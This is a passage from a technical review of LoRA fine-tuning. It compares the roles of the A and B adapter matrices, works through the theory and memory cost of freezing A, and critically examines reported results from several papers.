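If B holds most of what an adapter learns from a task, clients should gain more from sharing B than from sharing A. Ban and Ji tested this with eight clients, each training LLaMA2-7B on a different task from FLAN, a collection of language tasks phrased as instructions. After training, they scored every client's model on all eight tasks with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

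| Ranks of the clients' adapters | Sharing A | Sharing B |
|---|---|---|
| all 8 | 44.30 | 66.32 |
| from 8 to 64 | 40.76 | 50.30 |

Most of a client's score here comes from tasks it never trained on. A client that receives a shared A still has a B trained only on its own task, while a client that receives a shared B benefits from training on all eight tasks. The large gap is therefore good evidence that what transferred between tasks was mainly in B. It is much weaker evidence about which method a client should prefer for its own task. In the comparison with clients trained alone on their own data, sharing A scored 81.15 and sharing B scored 82.51 at equal ranks. On Qwen2-7B, the scores were 83.69 and 84.30.

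These clients trained for ten rounds of ten epochs at a learning rate of 5e-4, so A had far more opportunity to move than in the similarity experiments. Sharing A still transferred comparatively little. This extends the evidence about A's role to longer training, but the scores measure only task performance, not A's distance from A₀.

Ban and Ji suggest that conflicting gradients are another reason A learns slowly. When several B matrices share one A, the gradient of A is close to zero, and the parts of it that come from different B matrices often conflict. These conflicts may contribute, but A's gradient is small whenever B is small, even with one task, and under Adam a small gradient does not necessarily lead to small steps.

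### The task pattern in B

The comparison with the most tasks comes from Yin, Venkataramanan and colleagues (2025), in *IPA*. They adapted Flan-T5, an instruction-trained language model, to each of the 27 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of difficult reasoning problems. They started all 27 adapters from the same A₀ and trained each on a small number of examples until its training loss reached zero. They also fully fine-tuned a copy of the model for each task. For each task, they joined the entries of all the A matrices into one vector, and did the same for the B matrices and for the changes made by full fine-tuning. They then computed cosine similarities between the vectors.

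The trained A vectors stayed close to their shared starting point and varied little between tasks. The B vectors fell into clear groups of related tasks, and the weight changes from full fine-tuning fell into nearly the same groups. This is a stronger result about B than similarity across seeds, because full fine-tuning uses neither A nor B and so shows independently how the tasks relate. Yin and colleagues conclude that A mainly projects the input randomly, and propose replacing it with a projection fitted to the layer's inputs.

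The evidence that A contains no task pattern is weaker. B starts at zero, so the B vectors consist entirely of learned change, as do the full fine-tuning vectors, but the A vectors still include A₀, which is identical for every task. By the formula above, if each displacement is a tenth the size of A₀, the trained A vectors of two tasks have a cosine of 0.990 when their displacements are unrelated and 0.998 when their displacements have a cosine of 0.8. A block structure as strong as the one in B could therefore be almost invisible on a colour scale shared with B. Subtracting A₀ before computing the cosines would make the comparison fair.

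So the experiment supports the claim that A as a whole changes little, even when the adapter fits its training data completely. These cosines don't show whether the small change in A depends on the task.

### How the similarity scores differ

Yin and colleagues used flattened cosine, which treats each matrix as one long vector. In the running example, a 16 × 4096 matrix has 65,536 entries, so two unrelated random matrices have a cosine of 0, give or take about 0.004. Combining many layers narrows that range further.

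Cosine similarity between A matrices depends on the choice of basis for the row space. Runs from the same seed largely avoid this problem because they share A₀, which fixes the basis. When the seeds differ, a low cosine is weak evidence that the adapters behave differently. The same applies to B, because its columns correspond to the rows of the A₀ drawn for that run.

Principal angles compare two subspaces in a way that doesn't depend on the basis chosen for each. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on up to r angles. Ban and Ji's score is the average squared cosine of these angles. This is subspace overlap, which Zhu and colleagues also used, though the two papers name it differently. At rank 8, its chance level is about 0.002 in LLaMA2-7B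 and 0.008 in RoBERTa-large, whose inputs have 1,024 entries.

This score ignores how strongly A responds along each direction, so it can be very insensitive to learning. Suppose training adds one new input direction v to A, so that A = A₀ + s·uvᵀ for some vector u of 16 numbers. At least fifteen of the sixteen dimensions of the row space remain unchanged, however large s becomes. The overlap with the initial row space therefore cannot fall below 15/16, or about 0.94, even if almost all of A's response now goes through v. For a large enough s, the flattened cosine would show the change clearly. Comparing the strongest singular directions first, as Hu and colleagues did, would also show it.

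As applied here, all of these scores compare weights and treat every input direction as equally important. Canonical correlation more often compares activations, and one could apply it to the outputs Ax that two adapters produce on the same texts. That would be closer to what the adapters do, but r/d would no longer be the chance level, because two random A matrices both respond to the strong directions of Σ and their outputs can be related before any training.

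Shi and colleagues document a similar difficulty in comparisons between whole pretrained models. Two models can pass one similarity criterion and fail a stronger one, and the chance level of a score can depend on the effective dimension of the representations and on whether researchers take the maximum over layers. For LoRA, researchers could estimate a chance level without a formula by putting a second set of untrained A matrices through the same steps as the trained ones. The t-SNE plot in *HydraLoRA* has no numerical chance level, and the distance between two groups in such a plot does not reliably measure how different they are.

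### Ranks, learning rates and run lengths

How far these results extend depends on how much A could move during training. Ban and Ji's similarity experiments used rank 8 on the query matrices only, a learning rate of 3e-4 and three epochs. At that learning rate, an entry of A in LLaMA2-7B needs about 30 full Adam steps in the same direction to move by one initial standard deviation. If each step used 64 examples (a batch of 32, accumulated twice), the Qwen2-7B run on 3,000 examples lasted about 140 steps, and a run on all of Dolly-15K would take about 700. The LLaMA2-7B runs used only parts of Dolly-15K. Each run in the comparison of tasks used one category, and each client in the two-client test used 1,493 examples.

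In the Qwen2-7B run, 140 steps at a constant learning rate would leave A with a cosine similarity of about 0.94 to its initial value if the steps had random signs, and about 0.2 if they all agreed in sign. Inconsistent gradients over a short run would therefore be expected to leave A close to its initial value. This closeness doesn't show that A would stay there for ten times as many steps.

Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3 adapters for two epochs with a learning rate of 2e-4 and a batch size of 128. On the two datasets they used to study the effect of rank, this comes to about 880 steps for WikiSQL, a dataset of database queries, and about 6,100 for MNLI. If A's entries started at the usual size for GPT-3's width, about 26 steps in the same direction would move an entry by its initial standard deviation. Even the shorter run was long enough for A to change a lot, which may partly explain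 why their trained matrices shared directions while the later studies found little similarity between seeds.

Zhu and colleagues used ranks 8 and 16 in their GLUE experiments. Yin and colleagues report no rank, learning rate or step count for the 27-task comparison. Zero training loss shows that the adapters fitted their examples, but with few examples that can happen well before A has moved far. If an adapter's rank, learning rate or run length falls outside these settings, its trained A has to be compared with A₀ directly.

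## Why a random A can be enough when a random B is not

An adapter is not necessarily worse when A stays close to its random start. B acts after A, so it can make up for some of what a random A discards, provided the inputs are redundant. Nothing in the adapter acts after B, so the adapter cannot recover output directions missing from B. Zhu and colleagues formalized this observation in a least-squares argument. The argument explains fairly well why a random A should beat a random B, but less well why a random A should be good enough.

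Suppose a layer has two inputs that always share the same value, x, and two outputs that must both rise by x. If the read vector is fixed at random values a₁ and a₂, the adapter computes (a₁ + a₂)x. Unless a₁ and a₂ cancel, the write vector can rescale this number to get both outputs exactly right. If the write vector is fixed at random values b₁ and b₂ instead, the outputs can only change in the ratio b₁ : b₂, whatever the read vector is. The best read vector removes half of the squared error on average.

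### The least-squares model

Zhu and colleagues consider a single linear layer. The task's ideal weight matrix is W₀ + Δ, where Δ is the target change, and the training data are outputs of that ideal layer plus noise. The inputs average to zero, so their covariance is Σ. With α/r set to 1, the mean squared error of an adapter is

error = noise + Tr[(Δ − BA)Σ(Δ − BA)ᵀ]

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Without an adapter, the second term is Tr[ΔΣΔᵀ], the average squared length of the correction Δx that the task requires. The share of this quantity that an adapter removes is a convenient measure of how much of the target it captures.

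Suppose A stays fixed at a random matrix Q whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1. The best B is then

B* = ΔΣQᵀ(QΣQᵀ)⁻¹

and it removes Tr[ΔΣQᵀ(QΣQᵀ)⁻¹QΣΔᵀ] of the error. This is ordinary regression, with the r numbers in Qx as predictors and the required correction Δx as the outcome. Σ appears in the formula because B exploits correlations: if the numbers in Qx carry information about parts of x that Q discards, B uses it. The assumption about Q's rows costs no generality, since B can undo any invertible mixing of them.

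Now suppose B stays fixed at a random matrix U with perpendicular columns of length 1. The best A is

A* = UᵀΔ

and it removes Tr[UᵀΔΣΔᵀU]. A* is the target change projected onto the output directions that U provides, and Σ does not appear in it. A random U captures r/d_out of the target on average, for any Σ and any Δ. Redundant outputs don't help. Even if every required correction points in the same output direction, a random 16-dimensional subspace of a 4096-dimensional space contains only 0.4% of that direction's squared length on average.

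Zhu and colleagues prove that when U and Q are random, the lowest achievable error with B frozen is at least as large as with A frozen, with high probability as the layer's width grows relative to r.

### How the inputs determine the advantage

The size of the advantage depends on Σ. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Qx carries no information about the parts of x that Q discards. Freezing A then captures r/d_in of the target on average. In the running example, this is 0.4%, the same as freezing B, so the asymmetry disappears.

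At the other extreme, all inputs lie in a 16-dimensional subspace, so each input is x = Fn, where F is a fixed 4096 × 16 matrix and n is a list of sixteen numbers. Almost every random Q preserves all sixteen numbers, because the 16 × 16 matrix QF is almost always invertible. Zhu and colleagues point out that replacing A with Q and B with BAF(QF)⁻¹ then leaves the output of any trained adapter unchanged. A frozen random A therefore loses nothing, while a frozen random B still captures about 0.4%.

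A result from numerical linear algebra fills in the range between these extremes. Dereziński, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Precise expressions for random projections*, studied how much of a dataset survives compression by a random matrix. Applied here, their formula gives the share captured when the target depends on only one of Σ's principal directions. If the inputs have variance λ along that direction, the average share is about

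γλ / (1 + γλ)

where γ is a constant chosen so that the shares of all d_in principal directions add up to r. The approximation requires the inputs' variance to be spread over clearly more than r directions. The sum of r is exact in every case where A's r outputs are independent, so the input directions compete for a fixed total, and those with more variance get more of it.

The table gives average shares for the running example. They are original calculations, not measurements.

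| Inputs | Frozen A, target depends equally on all directions | Frozen A, target depends on a strong direction | Frozen A, target depends on a weak direction | Frozen B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variance in all 4096 directions | 0.39% | – | – | 0.39% |
| Variance 1 in 256 directions, 0.01 in the rest | 4.7% | 5.4% | 0.06% | 0.39% |
| 93% of the variance in one direction, the rest spread evenly | 93% | 99.5% | 0.37% | 0.39% |
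| All variance in 16 directions | 100% | 100% | – | 0.39% |

Freezing A is worse when the task depends on a weak input direction, as in the second row. There, a frozen random A captures about a seventh as much as a frozen random B. All sixteen numbers in Ax come mostly from the strong directions, and B cannot separate the weak signal from them. If A is trained, it can turn towards the weak direction and read it directly.

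This conflicts with the theorem, which allows any target. The proof by Zhu and colleagues compares only the averages of the two errors over random draws, which doesn't establish a high-probability result. It also relies on a trace inequality that can fail when the target depends on low-variance inputs. The theorem's ordering does hold on average for targets that depend equally on all input directions, and more generally for targets that depend mostly on the high-variance ones.

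The exception matters for an adapter that has to respond to something rare, such as a trigger phrase. A feature present in one token out of ten thousand adds little to Σ, so the direction that represents it can easily be weak. Such a task strongly favors changing A during training, and it is also the kind of task where people most want to read A as a detector.

### How concentrated real inputs are

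In most measurements, language models fall between the extremes, but they differ widely. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), models with very large activations in their middle layers, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B and GPT-2, need only one or two principal components there to account for 50–90% of the variance. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-7B need hundreds at every depth.

When most of the input variance lies in one direction, freezing A is no better than freezing B unless the task depends on that direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160M, a small language model, a single component accounts for 91–93% of the variance in five of the middle layers, compared with about 5% or less in untrained copies. The third row of the table describes inputs of this kind. The dominant direction takes up almost exactly one of A's sixteen dimensions, and the other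 fifteen are spread over the remaining 4095 directions.

In the same measurements, the top component's share was only 6% after Pythia's final normalisation step, which rescales the activations. Many of the matrices that LoRA adapts take their inputs from a similar step, so the raw activations may greatly overstate how concentrated those inputs are.

*Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) models the variance of the k-th component of feed-forward layers' hidden activations as proportional to k^(−p). When p is 1.5 or more, the top tenth of the components contain over 90% of the variance. When p is 0.8, it takes more than half of the components to reach 90%. With 4096 components, even the top tenth is about 410 directions, far more than the 16 in a rank-16 adapter.

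With realistic inputs, the model therefore supports the claim that a random A usually beats a random B, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that a random A is enough. In the second row, freezing A is twelve times better than freezing B for a target that depends on all directions equally, but it still misses 95% of the target. If frozen-A training works well in practice, part of the reason must lie outside this model. One possible reason is that a real task doesn't require any particular Δ, because many different changes, spread over dozens of adapted matrices, could produce the same answers.

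### Expressive power and training

The argument concerns what B could achieve with a random A, and A need not stay random if it is trained. When both matrices are trained, fitting the layer becomes reduced-rank regression, and *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) uses this equivalence to analyse LoRA. The best solution uses the r output directions along which the required corrections Δx are largest. If the columns of U are those directions, the best A is again UᵀΔ, up to an invertible mixing of its rows. So the optimal A depends on the target. In a model with equal-variance inputs, if Δ has rank 16 or less, the adapter captures all of it when A is trained, compared with 0.4% when A is random and frozen.

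When the inputs have only 16 dimensions, almost every A permits a perfect fit, so minimizing the error does not require a particular A, though training may still change it. A's tendency to stay near its non-zero starting value is a separate effect. Reversing the initialization mostly shifts that tendency to B but leaves the least-squares optimum unchanged.

Training can also fail to reach a perfect fit in a limited number of steps. A random 16 × 16 matrix such as QF typically shrinks some combinations of its inputs about fifty times more than others. B has to amplify those combinations to compensate, and plain gradient descent learns them thousands of times more slowly. "Loses nothing" is therefore true of the best possible B, which training may not find.

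### Classification losses and the first step

Language models predict the next token from a fixed vocabulary, so they train on a classification loss, which has no closed formula for the best B or A. Zhu and colleagues therefore compare gradients. For an input x with output gradient g, B's gradient is g(Qx)ᵀ when A is frozen at Q, and A's gradient is (Uᵀg)xᵀ when B is frozen at U. B's gradient thus uses a compressed input but the full output gradient, while A's uses the full input but only r numbers about how the output should change.

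In logistic regression, where the layer's outputs are class scores, g is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the one-hot vector for the correct class. Freezing A is the same as fitting an ordinary logistic regression on the compressed inputs, with every class score free to change. Freezing B restricts changes in the scores to a random r-dimensional subspace. This restriction has no effect if there are at most r classes, because a random B can then produce any change in the scores, but it matters for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Most adapters sit further inside the network, where layers have thousands of outputs but a task may need changes in only a few directions of the output space.

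Speed is a different matter from what each factor can eventually reach. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Driven Subspace Decomposition for Knowledge Sharing and Isolation in LoRA-based Continual Learning*, calculated the effect of one gradient step on B while A stays fixed. With learning rate η, the step changes the layer's output for the same input by

−η‖Ax‖²g

to first order. The output moves in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, by an amount proportional to ‖Ax‖², which they call the projection energy.

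*Direction or Magnitude?* (Wen, Song and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any Σ, the average projection energy of a random A with perpendicular unit rows is r/d_in of the inputs' squared length. An A built from the top principal directions of Σ passes on the most energy. But low energy doesn't imply a poor final fit. When the inputs span only 16 dimensions, a random A passes on only 0.4% of their squared length but preserves all the information in them, and B can restore the scale.

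The corresponding calculation for a step on A with B fixed gives an output change of −η‖x‖²BBᵀg. For random factors in a square layer, the expected reduction in the loss from the first step is the same whichever factor is frozen. The two cases differ afterwards. With B frozen, every change in the output stays within B's column space, however long training lasts. With A frozen, the change in the output can depend only on the part of the input that lies in A's row space. *CARE-LoRA* (2026) identifies this fixed input subspace as the main bottleneck of frozen-A training, and how much it limits training again depends on the inputs.

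### Bounds on generalisation

Zhu and colleagues also argue that freezing A can help an adapter generalise. Their bound limits the average gap between the error on new data and the error on n training examples:

gap ≤ √(2 ln 2 · s² · N / n)

Here N is the total number of bits used to store the trained parameters, and s describes how widely the loss varies. The bound holds because trained parameters can't contain more information about the training data than they have bits, and a frozen random matrix contains none. At q bits per parameter, an adapted matrix adds qr(d_in + d_out) bits to N if both factors train and qr·d_out if only B does. In a square layer, training only B halves this number, so the bound shrinks by a factor of √2. Training with A frozen can therefore use twice the rank for the same bound as training both factors.

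In a square layer, training only A gives the same bound as training only B, so the bound can't be used to choose which factor to freeze. It is also very loose. For a single adapter in the running example, with 16-bit parameters, 10,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is about 6 for B alone and 8.5 for both factors, but the true gap can't exceed 1. Getting the bound for B alone below 1 would take more than 360,000 examples.

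The bound also averages over random draws of the frozen matrix, whereas a practitioner usually trains with one draw. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that holds with high probability for a single draw, for every data distribution and every training algorithm that keeps the trained entries below a fixed size. Up to logarithmic factors, the gap grows at most like √(r/n), so quadrupling the rank can double it. The paper also gives an example in which the dependence on n can't be improved. When CLIP, a model that relates images to text, was adapted for image classification, the gap generally increased with rank, but more slowly than the bound.

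Kratsios and colleagues analyze the case where B is frozen and A is trained, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Their upper bound holds either way, but their proof of the lower bound works only for a random B. They attribute the advantage of training one factor to the fact that BA is linear in either factor alone but quadratic in both together. When both can grow, a small change in the parameters can have a much larger effect on the function. Like the upper bound, this argument applies equally to A and B. The result makes it safer to rely on a single random draw of the frozen matrix, but it doesn't favor a random A over a random B.

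### A test on trained adapters

Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth (2026), in *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?*, tested the least-squares explanation on trained language models. They used the one-layer analysis to predict the advantage of freezing A, then compared the prediction with the measured advantage in 40 configurations. The rank correlation was −0.36, so the measured advantage tended to be smaller where the predicted advantage was larger. They chose this test after seeing related results, and the failed prediction doesn't refute the general idea, but it is evidence against using the formula to forecast how much a given adapter will lose.

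One of their tasks also separates fit from generalisation. Llama-3.2-1B had to rewrite the named entities in a sentence as a fixed line of JSON. After long training at rank 2, the training loss was 0.000 with A frozen and 0.001 with B frozen, yet test accuracy was 11 to 16 points higher with A frozen. The least-squares argument doesn't explain this gap, because it is about how well each factor can fit, and both fitted almost perfectly. Parameter count doesn't explain it either, because the frozen-B adapters had fewer trainable parameters and the bound above would have favoured them.

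Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth suggest instead that the output directions that an adapter needs shift more during training than the input directions do. B can follow this shift only if it is trained. On a question-answering task, they compared the main directions of the gradient at the first and last steps, using a scale on which random subspaces score 0 and identical ones score 1. The score was 0.42 on the input side and 0.11 on the output side. In another experiment, they varied how much the frozen B overlapped with the output directions that ordinary LoRA had learned. Accuracy rose with the overlap on both tasks.

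Their hypothesis does not easily explain one of their own results: a completely random frozen A still did better than a frozen B, even though that A had no special relation to the stable input directions. The regression argument explains this result better, because B can use random projections of redundant inputs. Neither explanation covers all the evidence, so the cause remains unresolved.

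## What freezing A costs in practice

Frozen-A training leaves A at its random initial values and trains only B. This uses less memory. It reduced accuracy little or not at all in several experiments, but by several points in others. The results differ partly because some experiments compared the methods at equal rank, and others at an equal number of trainable parameters or the same learning rate.

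### What frozen-A training saves

*LoRA-FA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed freezing A mainly to save memory. During training, a layer must store the values it will later need to compute its gradients. With g again the output gradient, A's gradient (Bᵀg)xᵀ requires the whole input x, which is 4096 numbers per token in the running example. B's gradient g(Ax)ᵀ requires only the sixteen numbers in Ax. W₀ is already frozen and needs no gradient, so once A is frozen too, the layer can store Ax instead of x.

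The table applies the memory formulas of Zhang and colleagues to one layer of the running example, with a batch of 8,192 tokens in 16-bit precision.

| Trained | Trainable parameters | Gradients and optimiser state | Stored activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 131,072 | 0.79 MB | 67.4 MB |
| A only | 65,536 | 0.39 MB | 67.1 MB |
| B only | 65,536 | 0.39 MB | 0.26 MB |

Nearly all of the memory saving comes from the activations, so freezing B instead of A saves very little. Increasing the rank also takes little extra memory once A is frozen. Going from rank 16 to rank 32 adds only about 1 MB here.

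Freezing A saves a smaller share of a whole model's memory, because that memory also holds the pretrained weights and the activations of other operations. *CARE-LoRA* reports that freezing A lowered peak memory by 21% for T5-Base, a small language model, and by 17% for Mistral-7B. Each training step also took 5% less time on Mistral-7B. Zhu and colleagues measured increases in training speed of 55% on RTE and 12% on SST-2, a sentiment task. By contrast, Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth report that a frozen factor saved little memory or time. An implementation benefits only if it discards x, which it can't do while another operation still needs x.

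A later revision of the LoRA-FA paper replaces plain freezing with a version that also multiplies B's gradient by (r/α)²(AAᵀ)⁻¹, which brings the resulting change in W as close as possible to a step of full fine-tuning. With this correction, RoBERTa-base averaged 87.5 on six GLUE tasks, compared with 81.9 for ordinary LoRA. The 81.9 baseline looks weak, since LoRA on the query and value matrices alone scored 86.1. When A is random, AAᵀ is nearly a multiple of the identity, so the correction is close to a simple rescaling of the gradient. In the running example, the scaling factor is about 0.75, and Adam would largely cancel it.

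### Equal rank and equal parameter count

In a square layer, a rank-16 adapter with A frozen has as many trainable parameters as an ordinary rank-8 adapter. Comparing frozen-A and ordinary adapters at equal rank measures what training A adds, while comparing them at equal parameter count shows whether those parameters improve results more in A or in extra columns of B, each paired with another random row of A. Zhu and colleagues made both comparisons in 2024, on models that are now old.

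On seven GLUE tasks, RoBERTa-large averaged 87.2 with ordinary LoRA at rank 8. With A frozen, it averaged 87.4 at rank 8 and 87.5 at rank 16. With B frozen, it averaged 85.1 and 85.9 at those ranks. The published table lists 84.2 for frozen B at rank 8, but the seven task scores average 85.1. Freezing A therefore appears slightly better than training it, even at the same rank.

That small lead comes from the initialization. The frozen A had perpendicular rows of length 1, while the LoRA baseline started from the usual uniform distribution. The expanded results in the preprint by Zhu and colleagues allow a comparison with the same kind of start:

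| Start of A | A trained, rank 8 | A frozen, rank 8 | A frozen, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| perpendicular unit rows | 87.7 | 87.4 | 87.5 |
| usual uniform distribution | 87.2 | 87.2 | 87.1 |

With the same initialization, freezing A never improved scores and lowered them by at most 0.3 points. Differences this small mean little, because scores on CoLA, a grammar task, often varied by one to three points between runs. The reliable result is that freezing A barely lowered scores on these tasks, while freezing B lowered them by about two points.

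Some choices of frozen A perform badly. When Zhu and colleagues froze an A with linearly dependent rows or columns, accuracy on RTE fell to 51–53%, close to guessing. A banded matrix, whose non-zero entries lie near the diagonal, scored 83.5%, compared with 84.1% for a random one. If the band followed the ordinary diagonal, this A used at most a few dozen of the layer's 1,024 input coordinates. That would be strong evidence that the inputs are highly redundant for this task.

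Freezing either factor did lower scores in summarisation. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned BART-large, an older text-generation model, on XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries. At equal parameter counts, the ROUGE-1 scores were 43.78 for training both factors at rank 8, 42.91 for frozen A at rank 16 and 42.37 for frozen B at rank 16. Even with twice the rank, freezing A lowered the score by 0.87 points, more than the 0.54-point gap between freezing A and freezing B. On CNN/DailyMail, another news dataset, the order was the same but the differences were smaller, with scores of 43.96, 43.65 and 43.38.

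The MMLU results contain an error. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions, and printed these scores:

| Trained | Humanities | STEM | Social sciences | Other | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, rank 32 | 44.59 | 36.50 | 51.81 | 45.75 | 44.76 |
| B only, rank 32 | 44.17 | 36.00 | 46.88 | 45.14 | 45.36 |
| A only, rank 32 | 44.36 | 35.93 | 51.46 | 46.85 | 44.51 |
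| B only, rank 64 | 45.10 | 37.65 | 55.08 | 51.08 | 46.46 |

At rank 32, frozen A scores below ordinary LoRA in all four MMLU categories, but its reported average is higher. No fixed weighting of the categories can produce that, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. The simple mean of the four scores is 43.05, which would make frozen A the worst of the three adapters at this rank instead of the best. Both the preprint and the published version contain this row. The table therefore doesn't reliably support the claim that freezing A beats freezing B on MMLU at equal rank. At equal parameter count, frozen A at rank 64 did best, though the table doesn't report variation between runs.

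### Images, and a task that a frozen A could not fit

Zhu and colleagues also adapted a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model, on datasets from DomainBed. Each dataset combines images from several sources. The researchers trained on one source, and the table gives accuracy on that source, followed by average accuracy on the others. The last row comes from the preprint's appendix.

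| Dataset | Both trained, rank 8 | A frozen, rank 8 | A frozen, rank 16 | B frozen, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 73.5 / 56.4 | 77.4 / 75.8 | 79.1 / 75.4 | 76.7 / 72.5 |
| PACS | 94.9 / 75.6 | 92.5 / 72.6 | 93.5 / 73.8 | 92.0 / 66.3 |
| OfficeHome | 78.5 / 74.5 | 77.7 / 77.7 | 77.6 / 77.9 | 72.4 / 73.7 |
| TerraIncognita | 87.3 / 20.9 | 79.9 / 11.3 | 80.5 / 11.0 | 78.7 / 7.8 |

These results have been taken as evidence that freezing A helps a model generalise to new sources. The strongest support is a 19-point gain on VLCS, but most of it comes from one source, Caltech101, where ordinary LoRA scored 45% and frozen A scored 93%. Training only the classifier's last layer scored 91% there, so freezing A may have helped mainly by disturbing the pretrained features less. On PACS, freezing A lowered accuracy on both the training source and the others.

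Freezing A did the clearest harm on TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs from fixed cameras. Accuracy fell by about 7 points on the training location, and from 41% to between 14% and 17% at one of the other locations. Every method trained for 20,000 steps, so a short run is an unlikely explanation, and doubling the rank recovered less than one point on the training location. Zhu and colleagues also report that, with A frozen at rank 8, training accuracy there was only 0.9 points higher than test accuracy. The frozen-A adapter therefore scored about 81% on its own training images, below the 87% that ordinary LoRA reached on unseen images, which means it underfit the data. Full fine-tuning reached 95%, which suggests that this task requires larger changes to the model than the other three.

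### Which factor, or which directions

The frozen factor can be set from the pretrained weights instead of at random. PiCa freezes A on the strongest singular directions of those weights, while MiCA freezes B on the weakest. Because the methods differ in both the factor and the directions, comparing them doesn't separate the effects of the two choices. Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth separated these effects by testing all four combinations of factor and directions, choosing a learning rate for each on validation data.

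Their two main tasks were OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, with Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the JSON task described earlier, with Llama-3.2-1B. The JSON task counts an answer as correct if its format is right, whatever entities it lists. Test accuracy at rank 2, averaged over eight seeds, was as follows:

| Frozen factor and directions | JSON task | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| A, strongest | 77.08 | 53.25 |
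| A, weakest | 78.32 | 52.65 |
| B, strongest | 64.96 | 44.65 |
| B, weakest | 57.92 | 42.55 |

Switching the frozen factor changed accuracy by 9 to 20 points, and switching the directions changed it by at most 7. Freezing A gave higher accuracy than freezing B in all sixteen comparisons at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8, and fifteen of the differences remained significant after a correction for 258 tests. On the JSON task, the lead shrank from about 30 points at rank 1 to between 5 and 7 at rank 8, while on OpenBookQA it was still about 7 points at rank 8. From rank 16 upwards, the choice of directions had a larger measured effect on OpenBookQA than the choice of factor (3 to 6 points versus 1 to 3).

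The result extends to some newer and larger models. At rank 2 on OpenBookQA, frozen A scored 11 to 13 points higher with Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and it also scored higher with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 2025 model. With Llama-3.1-8B at rank 8, the advantage was clear for only one set of directions on each main task, but for both sets on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K (4.6 and 6.9 points). A reinforcement-learning run on a different model showed no detectable difference.

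Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth tested several other explanations for frozen A's lead over frozen B at rank 2. Freezing A usually leaves more trainable parameters than freezing B, because the adapted layers have more outputs than inputs in total. But frozen A still led by 7.9 points on OpenBookQA when they adapted only matrices with equal numbers of inputs and outputs. On the JSON task, it led by 3 to 14 points even when the frozen-B adapter had 9–30% more parameters. Frozen A also led at every learning rate they tried for frozen B, and when A was a random matrix instead of a set of singular directions.

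Training length mattered on OpenBookQA. After the main runs' 49 steps, frozen B had barely improved on the base model's 42.2%. With four times as many steps, frozen B rose to 48.5% on the strongest directions, while frozen A fell to 46.7%, possibly from overfitting. When the prompt asked for a letter as the answer and training lasted 893 steps, frozen A led by only 0.4 and 2.4 points on the two sets of directions. Much of frozen A's early lead on this task may therefore reflect faster learning.

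These comparisons are between freezing A and freezing B. Frozen A still scored slightly lower than ordinary LoRA at rank 2. An ordinary adapter with about as many parameters as the frozen-B adapter, and so about half the rank, scored 1.7 to 3.0 points higher than frozen A, although only one of the four differences was statistically clear.

Freezing A also did worse than freezing B on unfamiliar inputs and when adapters were merged. On sentences with two entities, which the JSON training data lacked, the model scored 4.9% with A frozen on the strongest directions and 33.8% with B frozen. When Slimane Ali and Ngwe Pouth merged three adapters into one model at rank 2, freezing A on the weakest directions lost 8.6 points more than freezing B. Both results are evidence against the idea that freezing A generally improves generalisation.

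### A fixed input subspace

The revised LoRA-FA paper by Zhang and colleagues presents a theorem that training one factor is as expressive as training both, but the theorem equates the two updates only approximately and doesn't bound the error. *CARE-LoRA* argues instead that freezing A can create a bottleneck by fixing the row space. The least-squares analysis supports this view, since B can make up for the fixed row space only to the extent that the inputs are redundant.

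*CARE-LoRA* (July 2026) presents a way to train A while keeping most of the memory saving. For each batch, the method works as follows:

1. It computes Ax for every token, as LoRA does anyway.
2. It finds the matrix M that best reconstructs the inputs from those r numbers by least squares.
3. It discards the inputs and stores only M and the values of Ax.
4. When it computes gradients, it uses the reconstructed inputs in the gradient for A. The gradient for B and the signal passed to earlier layers remain exact.

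On T5-Base at rank 8, this method matched plain LoRA's accuracy and used less than 1% more memory than frozen-A training, which was much less accurate. The table also includes plain-LoRA results from Yin and colleagues, who trained four language models on 170,000 commonsense examples and SigLIP-2, a model that relates images to text, on 19 image tasks. All comparisons are at equal rank.

| Source | Model and tasks | Rank | A frozen | A trained |
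|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CARE-LoRA* | T5-Base, five GLUE tasks | 8 | 81.0 | 85.2 |
| *CARE-LoRA* | T5-Base, five SuperGLUE tasks | 8 | 70.8 | 77.8 |
| *CARE-LoRA* | Mistral-7B, mathematics, code and instructions | 8 | 49.9 | 53.7 |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama-2 7B, commonsense | 32 | 73.8 | 77.6 |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama-3 8B, commonsense | 32 | 85.0 | 85.5 |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen-2.5 7B, commonsense | 32 | 85.7 | 86.3 |
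| Yin and colleagues | Gemma-3 4B, commonsense | 32 | 81.3 | 83.1 |
| Yin and colleagues | SigLIP-2, image classification | 8 | 70.7 | 74.7 |

Freezing A lowered the average in every row, by half a point to seven points. The losses were small for Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 and larger for two 2025 models, Gemma-3 and SigLIP-2, so freezing A doesn't consistently hurt newer models less.

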